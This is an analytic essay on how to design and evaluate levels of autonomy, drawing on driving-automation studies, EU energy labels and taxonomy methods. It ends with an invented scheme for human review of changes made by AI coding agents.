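However, the order depends on how involvement is measured. Feng and colleagues write that the user and the agent communicate most often at Level 2, so counting messages would put Level 2 below Level 1 in autonomy. Measuring involvement by the user's control keeps the levels in their intended order.

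An order can also save work in testing. In the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose, a certifier can start at the level they expect an agent to reach, then give the agent less help if it succeeds and more if it fails. If the levels had no order, the certifier wouldn't know which one to try next.

This shortcut assumes that more help never makes the results worse, but sometimes it does. Feng and colleagues accept that users may introduce errors when the information is too complex for them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that people and a system did worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. An agent might pass at Level 5, fail at Level 4 and pass at Level 3. A certifier who started at Level 4 would give it Level 3 and never discover that it could work alone.

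### What increases from A1 to A5

The lowest permission levels that Zheng and colleagues propose are harder to order. An A1 agent executes small tasks on request, but an A2 agent only advises. If the scale measured an agent's freedom to act, A2 would come below A1.

Zheng and colleagues write that independent action, scope of impact and the transfer of control all increase with the level. Their descriptions of the first three levels support this only in part:

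| What might increase | A1 | A2 | A3 | Does it increase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's freedom to act | Executes a small task | Only advises | Carries out a workflow | No |
| Scope of its work | One local task | Decision support | A workflow | Unclear |
| Person's distance from the work | Executes the task by calling the agent | Gives instructions | Supervises | Probably |

Only the person's distance from the work plausibly rises at each step, including the steps to A4, where people set goals, and A5, where they set policies.

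The order matters in practice because reviewers who find a level too risky are supposed to consider a lower one. If they decided that even A2 was too risky for ExxonMobil's oil-field system, the next level down, read literally, would let the system execute small tasks.

Zheng and colleagues may mean only that an A1 agent returns a result, as a program does when it labels the objects in a photo. They write that agents "now act" at A3, which suggests that agents don't act at A1. On this reading, the agent produces results at A1, advice at A2 and actions at A3, which is a sensible order. But they also give isolated manufacturing systems as an example of the capability that goes with A1, and those systems presumably act on the physical world. Defining the levels only by the person's job would avoid this problem.

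### Zero and the size of the steps

Eliot would accept letters or some other way of marking the order, but he prefers numbers because people already know that they show a progression. He also recommends giving each level a short name. He argues that the numbers should be chosen carefully because most sets of levels become better known by their numbers than by their names.

Critics see starting at zero as a habit of computer specialists, since most people start counting at one. Eliot replies that readers will easily understand a zero that means no autonomy. Starting at one can also cause confusion between scales. Level 1 means no autonomy on the virtual assistant scale that Eliot quotes from Galdon and colleagues, but a Level 1 driving feature already controls the steering or the speed. A reader who moves between the two could easily be off by one level.

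A Level 0 that means no automation can also mislead people into assuming that a Level 4 feature has twice as much automation as a Level 2 feature. Such ratios make sense only if the steps between levels are also equal, and nobody has shown that they are. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, describe a significant increase between the second and third levels of their capability scale, but suggest that some organizations could merge the first two.

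Eliot compares unequal steps between autonomy levels to the Richter scale for earthquakes, on which each whole number represents a tenfold increase in the size of the recorded waves. He recommends numbering the levels with ordinary counting numbers and trying to explain that they rise by orders of magnitude. Some people would instead number them 1, 20, 100 and so on to show how large the jumps are, but he rejects this because people would struggle to remember the numbers.

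A better reason to reject those numbers is that designers of autonomy levels usually have no measurement to base them on. Seismologists calculate magnitude from measurements of the waves, so the size of each step has a definite meaning. Without such a measurement, 20 would be as arbitrary as 2 while looking more precise. Eliot likewise has no basis for saying that the levels rise by orders of magnitude, since he doesn't say what quantity is growing or how anyone could measure it.

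### Whether higher means better

People can mistake even a sound order of levels for a development plan. Bradshaw and colleagues quote a report in which the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, complained that people often misread Sheridan's levels as "scaffolds of increasing difficulty". Planners had tried to turn the levels into roadmaps for developing new systems, which the board called unproductive. It recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy.

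Part of the objection is that ordered levels encourage developers to aim for higher ones. The usual reply is that a level measures autonomy, not value. Feng and colleagues recommend Level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise and for people learning a skill. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

Developers don't have to reach the levels in order. Even inclusion concerns only what a finished system can do, and a developer can build several abilities at once. Airport shuttles were operating at Level 4 decades before anyone sold a Level 3 car. A company can also move a system to a lower level, as ExxonMobil could with its drilling-data agent.

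These replies are correct but may not reach the people who need them. SAE International puts its warning about merit near the end of a 41-page standard, which most people who hear "Level 4" will never read. If Eliot is right that people mainly remember the numbers, the level names are a better place to correct the impression that higher levels are better. "Collaborator" and "observer" describe different jobs without ranking them, while "partial" and "full" automation make the lower level sound unfinished.

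The Defense Science Board's complaint applies most strongly to using levels to plan research. The board pointed out that a mission involves many functions, and that people and computers can divide each one differently at any given moment. A driver who wants to know whether to watch the road has a much simpler question and can answer it using an ordered set of levels, even if those levels would make a poor research plan.

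## Applicability, usefulness and understandability: whether levels help

A set of levels can be complete, concise, distinct and well ordered without helping the people it is for, so Eliot adds three criteria about its users. People should be able to place real systems at the levels (applicability), make better decisions as a result (usefulness), and easily grasp and explain the levels (understandability). A driver, for example, can use a level to decide whether to watch the road only if they know what the level means.

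Here are three ways to sort contract-review software, each of which fails on a different criterion:

| What the levels measure | Can people apply them? | Do they improve a decision? | Do lawyers grasp them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a good lawyer's wisdom the program has | No, because nobody can measure it | No | Roughly |
| How many clicks it takes to start a review | Yes | No | Yes |
| A statistical error score from six technical tests | Yes | Yes, the firm's technical staff choose better programs | No |

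The error score may be good enough if only the technical staff use it. It becomes a problem if the firm shows lawyers the level on screen so they know how carefully to check each contract. Eliot writes that obscure levels will probably undermine applicability and usefulness too, but that depends on whether the people who act on a level understand it.

### When a label does more harm than good

An example shows how much can depend on understanding. Suppose a law firm sends equal numbers of contracts to two programs. One makes a serious mistake in 10% of contracts and the other makes none. Having a lawyer check a contract costs $10 and catches every mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs $300.

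| What the lawyers do | Average cost per contract |
|---|---|
| Check everything, because the programs have no labels | $10 |
| Read the labels correctly and check only the weaker program | $5 |
| Think both labels mean "works alone" and check nothing | $15 |

The labels are accurate in both of the last two rows. If *q* is the share of contracts that go to lawyers who misread the labels, the average cost with labels is

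5(1 − *q*) + 15*q* = 5 + 10*q*

This is less than $10 only if *q* is below 50%. If a mistake cost $3,000, misreading the labels at that rate would cost $150 per contract, and the labels would save money only if *q* were below about 3%. A scale for dangerous systems therefore must be much easier to understand than a scale for harmless ones.

### Use, popularity and rigor

Nickerson and colleagues propose that a taxonomy is useful if others use it. They call this test tautological, which it is if using a taxonomy means making better decisions with it. If using it just means adopting it, the test isn't a tautology, but it can give the wrong answer, since the law firm in this example could adopt its labels and still lose money on every contract.

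Eliot argues that a level set can be both popular and rigorous, particularly if the designer plans for both instead of relying on luck. He is responding to people who would say that a set doesn't need to be popular, and that trying to make it popular makes it less rigorous.

He is right that the two can coexist, but his critics need only show that more of one sometimes means less of the other. Adding an exception to a definition, for example, can make it more precise but harder to remember. The driving levels have both rigorous definitions and short labels, and they are probably the best-known autonomy levels in the world, so they are a good test of whether the public understands popular levels.

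### How many levels drivers distinguish

For *Levels of driving automation from a user's perspective* (2020), researchers asked 247 people to read one-sentence descriptions of 20 driving functions and rate how automated each one was on a seven-point scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to group functions whose ratings tended to rise and fall together across participants. They interpreted the three resulting groups as three levels of automation and concluded that users don't distinguish the five or six levels in established taxonomies.

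That conclusion goes further than the method allows. Suppose every participant rated a traffic jam system exactly three points higher than cruise control. The two sets of ratings would be perfectly correlated, so the analysis would tend to group the functions together, even though everyone agreed that one was much more automated. The number of groups can also change depending on which functions participants rate.

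However, *Constructing a mental model of automation levels* also arrived at three levels by a different method, analyzing how 25 participants sorted cards about driving automation according to their own understanding.

Three levels might be almost enough for a driver. The six driving levels give people roughly four jobs: driving, supervising the system, standing by to take over, and riding as a passenger. Someone who thinks in only three levels has to merge two of these jobs. If they merge supervising with standing by, they may stop watching the road when they still need to watch it. Earlier survey research by Seppelt and colleagues suggests that people do confuse these two jobs, because they could tell the extremes of the scale apart but had trouble with the levels in between.

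For *Levels of What?* (2021), Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues had 20 drivers, none of whom worked in the car or technology industries, each spend about 90 minutes in a modified Volvo on real roads around San Francisco. The car seemed to drive itself, but a member of the research team was driving from the back seat with a hidden steering wheel and pedals. Participants could turn on a Level 2 system whenever they liked and a Level 4 system in slow, heavy traffic.

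In interviews afterward, the participants understood that they had to pay attention with the Level 2 system and could do other things with the Level 4 system. They were less clear about the rest:

- Several weren't sure who was in control at Level 2 and described control as shared, although the driver was responsible the whole time.
- Some thought the Level 4 system would notice traffic lights and signs, which it couldn't do.
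- One thought that the Level 2 system was mostly for congestion and the Level 4 system was better for cruising speeds, which was nearly the reverse of the truth.

Novakazi and colleagues conclude that the drivers combined information about the traffic, the vehicle and their own role, rather than thinking in terms of levels or even a simple split between driving and not driving. The researchers suggest that designers should help drivers answer three questions: "When can I use the system?", "What does the vehicle do?" and "What do I do?" A level number mainly helps drivers answer the last question.

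The good result about attention is weaker than it looks, because the researchers explained the driver's responsibilities twice before the drive, and a person who rents a car may get no explanation. The study also compared two very different systems and didn't include Level 3. Novakazi and colleagues expect drivers to be more confused by a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3.

### What drivers infer from a name

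Many drivers may never see the SAE level of the system they are using. Kim and colleagues found that owner's manuals for Level 2 systems from companies including Tesla, Ford, BMW and Nissan use each company's product name instead of the level. Drivers are more likely to come across levels in news articles or at a dealership.

In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed 2,005 US drivers by telephone to study what people infer from product names. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random, without mentioning the carmaker or describing what the system did. About 800 people answered questions about each name.

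The name "Autopilot" misled the most people. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), a summary from the US insurance industry's road safety institute, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

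All five systems were Level 2, so people drew different conclusions about systems that give the driver the same basic job. The question about hands is an imperfect test because Cadillac's Super Cruise checks where the driver is looking instead of whether their hands are on the wheel, but napping is clearly wrong for all five.

A survey like this measures what people believe after hearing a name over the phone. AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment in which 90 drivers received training on the same Level 2 system and then drove. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasized what the system could do, and half about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and included all the important safety information.

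The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe, wrongly, that the system would respond to hazards such as a construction worker standing in the road. On a 31-mile highway drive, this group kept their hands off the wheel for longer and were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly turned itself off. Driving didn't correct many of the false beliefs, and some of the differences between the groups grew.

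The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the name, because the name and the emphasis of the training changed together. Four groups, one for each combination of name and training, would have separated the two effects. Still, the results show that accurate information can leave people with a false impression if the emphasis is wrong, which is a risk for any short label.

Regulators can also press companies to change a name. In October 2026, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving as Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as a way to help get the system approved in Europe. The system is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States,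 so researchers could compare what drivers in the two places believe about it, though the drivers would differ in other ways too.

### Modes for the public

Kim and colleagues point out that SAE International wrote its levels for technical experts, not for the general public. It is still reasonable to judge the levels by whether they confuse the public, because SAE's own guiding principles include usefulness for the media and public discourse.

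Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop to find out how different groups use the levels. They found that carmakers use levels in publicity and to set early goals for a new model, then switch to specific features as development goes on. Policymakers use levels to explain automation to the public but write regulations about particular features and requirements. This suggests that levels are most useful at the start of a discussion. The evidence is thin, though, because the workshop had only seven participants, all of them experts, and none took part simply as an ordinary driver.

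One alternative is to give the public a few modes and leave the full levels to specialists. PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, from a public education campaign, recommends modes as a complement to the SAE levels, which it says take an engineer's view. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, whose earlier levels SAE International adapted, uses three modes for the public:

| Mode | The person's job | Closest SAE levels |
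|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Keep full responsibility for driving | 1 and 2 |
| Automated | Take over when the system asks | 3 |
| Autonomous | Ride | 4 and 5 |

These three modes and ordinary manual driving match the four jobs described above. The European research project MEDIATOR instead put Levels 3 and 4 in a single category. That list is just as short, but it doesn't show whether the person has to be ready to take over.

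Better wording alone may not be enough to make levels understandable. Kim and colleagues describe a study in which Seppelt and colleagues tested names for the six levels. People understood "assistive driving" better than "driver assistance", but no wording emerged as best for Levels 2, 3 and 4.

### Whether levels help designers

Designers can use levels even if drivers don't understand them. The main evidence that this is worthwhile is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a system does more of a given function or takes on later functions, such as choosing an action instead of only analyzing information.

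| As the degree of automation rises | Effect |
|---|---|
| Performance when the automation works | Improves |
| The person's workload when the automation works | Falls, but less consistently |
| Performance when the automation fails | Gets worse |
| The person's awareness of the situation | Gets worse |

The harmful effects seemed most likely when a system went from analyzing information to selecting actions. If this holds generally, a designer who moves a system across that boundary should expect people to cope less well when the system fails. A legal program would cross it by going from summarizing cases to recommending which motion to file.

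In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a debate about whether levels are a good basis for design. Mica Endsley and Christopher Wickens defended them, citing evidence that the level of automation affects how well people perform and how aware they are of what is going on. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning asked whether it was time to abandon levels. They doubted that results from simplified tasks would carry over to complex workplaces such as nuclear power plant control rooms.

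Novakazi and colleagues cite David Kaber's 2018 article both for the benefits of levels and for the criticism that existing taxonomies give designers no basis for their work.

These positions can be reconciled, because designers can use a level to predict a problem even if it doesn't show them how to solve it. In a second study that IIHS summarizes, for example, eighty people watched videos of the dashboard display in a Mercedes with adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Most struggled to understand what was happening when the system hadn't detected a car ahead because that car was still out of range. Brief training helped people notice when lane centering was inactive, though they often couldn't explain why. A designer who knows that the car is Level 2 knows that the driver must notice such lapses, but not which icon or sound would get the driver's attention.

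The doubt about complex workplaces is harder to resolve. More laboratory experiments wouldn't show whether the same trade-off appears when trained operators do their normal work.

In 2012, the US Defense Science Board had already advised against relying on levels. It objected that planners turned levels into roadmaps, and that levels focus attention on the computer instead of on how people and the computer work together. It recommended that designers instead consider which people in the chain of command share the work with the machine, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what trade-offs each division involves.

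This advice was the judgment of an expert panel, not the result of an experiment comparing teams that used levels with teams that didn't.

### Levels for AI agents in use

Companies are now applying levels to AI agents. The drilling-data agent that Zheng and colleagues describe is capable of C4 but is permitted to work only at A3, where a person approves its important actions. The company allowed a level as high as A3 because staff can check the agent's results against an independent record and reverse its repairs. Each component agent also reasons for only three or four steps at a time, since language models are less reliable over longer chains.

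Reviewers placed a working system at a level and gave reasons, which is good evidence of applicability. Zheng and colleagues also write that their two examples demonstrate the framework's effectiveness in managing risk, but they don't report how many errors the levels prevented or compare their reviews with reviews that didn't use levels.

Much of the risk assessment also relied on the company's existing process. Reviewers decide whether a risk is acceptable with questionnaires the company already had, and its wider framework for responsible AI had been running for two years. Reviewers might have imposed the same controls on the drilling-data agent without the label A3. Zheng and colleagues could time reviews with and without the levels to see whether the levels at least save time. They plan to study how judgments about levels vary across applications.

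Liu and colleagues reuse the five user roles from Feng and colleagues for a different purpose, which is to help set an agent's risk tier:

| User's role | Contribution to the risk tier | Examples of controls for that tier |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or collaborator (Levels 1 and 2) | Low | Documentation and audit logs |
| Consultant or approver (Levels 3 and 4) | Medium | Limits on behavior and a kill switch |
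| Observer (Level 5) | High | Validation by a third party |

The roles are easy to apply here, but they may not lead to better decisions. Feng and colleagues describe a calculator agent that runs unattended all day. It is Level 5 if its user only observes, and Liu and colleagues' rules put every Level 5 agent in the high tier. A company would then have to consider third-party validation for the calculator agent, even if it scored low on data sensitivity, reversibility and every other factor.

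Levels that suit one purpose can fail at another. Feng and colleagues defined their levels by how involved the user is, but risk also depends on what the agent can damage. Liu and colleagues score such factors, but their rule for Level 5 overrides the scores. They illustrate the framework with an example and don't report whether it reduced harm in real companies.

### Good structure and poor fit

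A set of categories can look excellent and still fit real cases badly. Lu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ATLAS* by comparing five automated ways of building a taxonomy of software repositories, the online collections of files that make up software projects. They used 2,001 repositories from GitHub.

Their structural score, *S*, is the average of three measures:

- how clear and distinct the categories are, and how well they fit under the categories above them;
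- whether the categories become more specific along each path down the taxonomy;
- whether categories at the same level of the same branch belong together.

A separate measure of fit, *F*, is the share of assigned repositories that really belong in their category. The combined score also includes coverage, *C*, which penalizes an incomplete taxonomy:

combined score = *C* × 2*SF* / (*S* + *F*)

| How the taxonomy was built | Structure | Fit | Combined |
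|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that saw no repositories | 85.7% | 43.1% | 54.4% |
| A language model that saw a sample once | 77.9% | 73.9% | 66.5% |
| ATLAS, which revises categories when repositories don't fit | 76.5% | 91.4% | 83.1% |
| A language model that started from GitHub's topic tags | 54.8% | 88.9% | 67.8% |
| Software that grouped similar descriptions | 44.4% | 76.5% | 56.2% |

The taxonomy with the best structure had the worst fit. Its coverage was 94.8%, so most repositories had a category, but it was usually the wrong one. The formula penalizes the imbalance between structure and fit more than an ordinary average, which would give 64.4% for scores of 85.7% and 43.1%.

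The comparison may be a little unfair to that taxonomy. Its method was designed to organize terms, so Lu and colleagues had to add a step for classifying repositories. The scores also came from AI judges. A second judge from a different company scored the fit even lower, at 34.3%, but ranked the five combined scores in the same order.

Autonomy levels that a designer works out by reasoning alone may not fit real products. A taxonomy of software repositories carries a similar risk, although one with many branches can fail in more ways than a six-step scale. Eliot built his seven levels by reasoning and didn't sort a sample of legal products to see whether they fit. Clear and distinct levels would get a good structural score, but a designer can test their applicability only by sorting real products.

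Good fit doesn't guarantee usefulness either, so Lu and colleagues also tested whether their taxonomy helped find an alternative to a given piece of software in the same category. The taxonomy's first suggestion was a real alternative 85.7% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a list compiled by people and 55.6% for GitHub's topic tags. Nickerson and colleagues had suggested a similar test, judging some taxonomies by how easily people find related things. But the results varied from case to case. For one program that tests software interfaces, all of the first five suggestions from the tags were right, but only one of the five from the taxonomy was.

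Chellingi, G and Bagal (2026), in *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies*, studied taxonomies that companies use to send customer complaints to the right team. They compared two already in use with four built by an AI agent. All six passed the usual checks on names and structure. But in the AI-built taxonomies, between a third and three-quarters of the complaints fell under more than one top-level category, compared with about a fifth in the existing ones. Two teams could easily work on the same complaint, or each could leave it to the other. The comparison somewhat favors the existing taxonomies because their builders had used similar checks. The study also didn't observe any teams at work.

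A designer of autonomy levels could test more directly whether the levels help by giving two groups of lawyers the same work from the same ten programs. One group would get level labels, and the other would get a one-sentence description of each program. The designer would then compare how many mistakes each group caught and how long they spent checking. If the labels didn't help the lawyers catch more mistakes or save time, the one-sentence descriptions would be the better choice.

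## When the criteria conflict: building a level set step by step

A designer can test a level set against every criterion and still face hard choices, because a change that improves the set on one criterion often makes it worse on another. Nickerson and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may conflict and leave such cases to the researcher's judgment. That judgment is easier if the designer knows what is lost with each choice.

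### What each conflict trades away

Nickerson and colleagues write that robustness "can conflict" with conciseness. Robustness may require more categories than conciseness allows. If the systems in scope need nine kinds of supervision and the supervisors can tell only five apart, no single scale will satisfy both criteria. The designer then has to narrow the scope or accept that some systems at the same level need different supervision.

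Completeness can conflict with foolproofness, as with Eliot's semi-autonomous Level 3. Keeping the level makes it easier for vendors to exaggerate, but removing it could put a greatly improved product at the same level as a basic one, so buyers wouldn't see the improvement.

SAE International decided against a level between 2 and 3. In the SAE interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the driving standard, rejected the label "Level 2-Plus," saying, "There are no in-betweens!" But suppliers were already using the label. Wendling expected legal liability and competitors to deter anyone from claiming Level 3 for a Level 2 feature. A supplier who says "Level 2-Plus" runs less of that risk, because the standard has no definition of the label that the feature could fail to meet.

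Stability can conflict with fit to current practice. A set that never changes gradually stops matching the products people use, but if it changes often, people can't compare old ratings with new ones. The EU's energy label for household appliances has had both problems. As appliances improved, more of them reached the top classes, leaving those below D almost empty, according to the European Commission's *Improved EU energy label* (2021). Consumers also had trouble seeing the difference between A++ and A+++. The EU therefore returned to a plain A to G scale with stricter requirements. The European Commission explained in 2020 that an A+++ fridge could become a C without becoming less efficient.

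The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) states that the label revisions published in 2019 had taken four to five years. During a four-month transition, suppliers had to provide both the old and new labels, which were rarely comparable because the test methods had often changed as well. Shops seem to have coped, since 63% of the dealers who answered a survey found the relabeling easy or very easy.

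SAE International has instead kept its six levels and revised the text around them. Wendling compares the standard to a constitution, with other documents supplying the detail. The 2021 edition, for example, used the existing levels to classify driverless vehicles that get remote help. A vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car is Level 3 if a remote worker steers it past with a joystick, and Level 4 if the worker only sends instructions and the vehicle drives itself past.

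A designer can also make later changes easier. SLSA, a set of security levels for software, originally had a single scale from 1 to 4. Its designers replaced this with separate tracks, each with its own levels, so that they could add tracks "without invalidating previous levels" (SLSA, *Security levels*). They have since added a track for source code and reorganized its levels while it was still a draft (SLSA, *What's new*), before anyone had official ratings to lose. The drawback is that users have to follow more than one rating.

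### Three ways to justify a criterion

When two criteria conflict, it helps to ask why each one is on the list. A criterion may follow from the definition of a level, so a set that ignores it isn't really a level set. It may serve the scale's purpose, and could be unnecessary for a scale with a different purpose. Or there may be evidence that meeting it helps people use the scale.

| Criterion | Main justification | When a designer can give it up |
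|---|---|---|
| Scope | What a level is: a category has to sort something | Never |
| Completeness | What a level is: everything in scope needs one | For a quality mark, which can leave some products unrated |
| Differentiable | What a level is: nothing can be at two levels at once | Never entirely, but agreement between raters matters less if one person assigns every level |
| Logical progression | What a level is: levels have an order | When the categories are called something else, such as modes |
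| Usefulness | Purpose | Never |
| Sufficiency of reason | Purpose | For research that keeps fine distinctions in case they matter later |
| Applicability | Purpose | For purely theoretical work |
| Foolproofness | Purpose | When nobody gains from a wrong level |
| Occam's razor | Purpose | When software handles the levels and people don't have to |
| Understandability | Purpose, with some evidence | When only specialists use the levels |

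Some of these entries are debatable. Kundisch and colleagues, for instance, accept gaps in completeness if the designer justifies them. Eliot wants levels that people can apply, but concedes that a purely abstract set might be useful to scholars.

The evidence is thin for every criterion except perhaps understandability. In the experiment with "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist", drivers who understood the same system less well also used it less carefully. The EU's surveys suggested that a plain A to G scale would guide consumers better, since people couldn't easily tell what A++ and A+++ meant. That is a reason for clearer names but not necessarily for fewer classes, so the surveys aren't clear evidence for Occam's razor.

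A designer can therefore start by keeping the criteria that follow from what a level is, then choose among the rest based on the scale's purpose. For its private scale, a company might accept a boundary that a dishonest vendor could exploit if that boundary makes the levels easier to use.

### Nickerson's procedure

The procedure that Nickerson and colleagues propose makes the designer think about the purpose before creating any categories. It has seven steps:

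1. Choose a meta-characteristic, which is the property from which all the categories must follow.
2. Choose the conditions for stopping.
3. Decide whether to work from cases or from concepts in this round.
4. Select some objects (from cases) or think of possible categories (from concepts).
5. Look for what the objects have in common (from cases) or for objects that fit the categories (from concepts).
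6. Create or revise the taxonomy.
7. Stop if it meets the conditions. Otherwise, return to step 3.

The meta-characteristic depends on who will use the taxonomy and why. Nickerson and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of computers for customers. The categories should follow from properties such as processor speed and memory if the customers care about processing power, or from properties such as how many applications can run at once if they care about how they will use the computer. Designers can't always identify the meta-characteristic at the start, and Nickerson and colleagues admit that theirs sometimes became clear only partway through.

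A designer who knows the field well but has few cases should start from concepts, and one with many cases but little knowledge should start from the cases. A designer with neither should learn more before building a taxonomy. Kundisch and colleagues recommend at least one round of each approach.

The first objective stopping condition is that the result fits the definition of a taxonomy. Nickerson and colleagues list eight more from which designers can choose. For a single scale, these reduce to six, because one is about duplicate dimensions and another about duplicate combinations of categories:

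- The designer has examined every object or a representative sample.
- Every level contains at least one object.
- No level duplicates another.
- The last round added no levels.
- The last round didn't merge or split any levels.
- The last round didn't merge or split any objects.

The subjective conditions are the five attributes of a useful taxonomy, which the designer has to judge.

Designers don't have to use every objective condition. The EU left class A of its new energy label empty at first to make room for better products, which would break the rule that every level contains an object. In *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops*, Eckert and Kautz (2026) left that rule out of the conditions for their taxonomy of beginners' programming difficulties. They also arranged their categories in a hierarchy instead of independent dimensions, and explained why. Designers are often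 less open about such choices. Of the 160 taxonomy-building articles that Kundisch and colleagues examined, 53% clearly stated a meta-characteristic and 48% reported their stopping conditions.

Nickerson and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on mobile applications. They began with three applications and two dimensions, and after six rounds they had 15 applications and seven dimensions. The last round added three applications without changing the taxonomy, so they stopped. They judged the result concise, even though its dimensions allow 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations for 15 applications. Another designer might reasonably have disagreed, which is a weakness of any subjective condition.

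The procedure doesn't check whether categories are in order or whether a vendor could abuse them, so a designer of autonomy levels has to add both checks.

### An illustration: review levels for coding agents

The company, sample agents and levels in this example are invented. The company's programmers use AI agents to write code. Each change normally goes through four steps: someone edits the code, submits the change for review, merges it into the company's shared code, and releases it to customers. The company wants a set of levels for deciding what human review a change needs.

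The set covers every change that includes code written by an agent. It doesn't need a Level 0, because changes written entirely by people are out of scope. Each level applies to one agent, with its current settings, working on one kind of change, so an agent that can merge spelling corrections but not payment code has two levels. *Soei* (2026), which proposes ways to keep evidence of what coding agents do, also grants levels separately for each class of task, and lowers them automatically if the agent's results get worse.

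The company chooses as its meta-characteristic the furthest step an agent can take before a person approves its work. This suits the purpose because the review has to happen before the next step. Working from concepts, the company comes up with eight candidate levels:

- A: completes the line that a programmer is typing.
- B: writes a block of code for a programmer to accept or reject.
- C: edits files, with a programmer approving each edit.
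- D: finishes a change that a person assigned and submits it for review.
- E: chooses its own tasks, finishes the changes and submits them for review.
- F: is "semi-autonomous", merging the changes it is confident about and asking a person about the rest.
- G: merges any change that passes automated tests, for a person to release.
- H: merges and releases changes.

It then works from cases by sorting twelve sample agents. The last column gives the level each agent has in the finished set.

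| | Sample agent | Candidates that fit | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autocomplete in a code editor | A | 1 |
| 2 | Chatbot whose code a programmer pastes in | B | 1 |
| 3 | Editing agent that asks before each edit | C | 1 |
| 4 | The same editing agent with automatic approval on | D | 2 |
| 5 | Agent that fixes the bugs people assign to it | D | 2 |
| 6 | Agent that looks for outdated components and submits updates | E | 2 |
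| 7 | Team of agents that check one another's work before submitting it | D | 2 |
| 8 | Agent that merges its own change after a person approves it | D and G | 2 |
| 9 | Agent that merges the spelling corrections people request | G | 3 |
| 10 | Agent that merges whatever it rates as low-risk | F | 3 |
| 11 | Agent that updates and releases website text | H | 4 |
| 12 | Agent that changes settings directly on a live server | None | 4 |

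Ten of the agents fit exactly one candidate. Agent 8 fits two because "merges" could mean carrying out the merge or deciding that it should happen. Real records have the same ambiguity. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) studied 29,585 proposed code changes involving five AI coding tools and found 54 that an automated account had merged. A person had already reviewed 33 of these. The records show who carried out each merge but not who decided on it. The company therefore defines its levels by approval, which puts agent 8 with the other agents whose work a person reviews before the merge.

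Agent 12 doesn't fit any candidate level because it changes the live system without merging anything. The company doesn't need to add a level for it, because rewording H as "puts changes into use" covers both this agent and the one that releases website text.

Next, the company looks for levels it can merge or drop. With A, B and C, a programmer accepts each piece of code before keeping it. The review is the same for all three, so they become one level under the merge test.

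D and E also become one level, because a reviewer has to read the whole change whether a person or the agent chose the task. Who starts the work is a separate facet from who approves it. For three of the five tools that Chung and Hassan studied, agents started at least 96% of the proposed changes, yet automated accounts approved fewer than 0.1%. Keeping E would also have made the levels harder to rank. The agent that looks for outdated components chooses its own work but can't merge it, while the spelling agent can merge its work but doesn't choose it, so neither is more autonomous in both respects.

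Completeness and foolproofness conflict at F. A team that wanted lighter reviews could call almost any agent semi-autonomous, so the company drops that level. Dropping it leaves no gap. An agent's confidence in its own work doesn't count as a person's approval, so the agent that merges whatever it rates as low-risk can go in the same level as the spelling agent.

The company now has four levels:

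| Level | Furthest step before a person approves | Review the change needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose an edit | The programmer checks each edit, followed by the usual review of that programmer's work |
| 2 | Submit a finished change | A reviewer reads the whole change before the merge |
| 3 | Merge the change | A release manager checks it before release |
| 4 | Put the change into use | Someone checks a sample afterward and can reverse the changes |

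Each of the twelve agents has exactly one level, and each level lets an agent go one step further without approval. The order would nearly pass Guttman's test, but the live-server agent is an exception because it skips the merge. Risk isn't part of the scale, so the company also sets a maximum level for each kind of change, such as Level 2 for payment code.

This round merged levels, so the company needs another round before it can stop. Kundisch and colleagues advise evaluating a taxonomy on new objects, so the company classifies three more agents. One writes automated tests and submits them for review, so it is at Level 2. Another reverses faulty releases without asking, so it is at Level 4. The third only comments on code that people wrote, so it is out of scope. None requires changing the levels, and the company judges that four levels are few enough to remember and enough to assign reviews.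 A real company would also have two engineers independently rate its actual agents and calculate kappa.

*Soei* has five levels for a similar range of agents, but uses them to decide what evidence an agent must provide before it gets more freedom. It has a separate level for agents that build on one another's work, because these need a record of every handoff. It also puts merging and deployment together at the top level. The invented company has no separate level for agents that build on one another's work, and it puts merging and deployment at different levels, because it cares about who reviews the change and when.

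### Where the example is weak

The invented levels depend on a person's approval, but people may approve work without reviewing it carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company could follow the rule for Level 2 and still have little real review. The company's records might not reveal the problem. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look the same in their own records. Limiting the size of each change might help more than adding another approval.

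The survey also offers some support for requiring Level 4 changes to be reversible. In the responses to its question about giving agents more autonomy, 59% called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.

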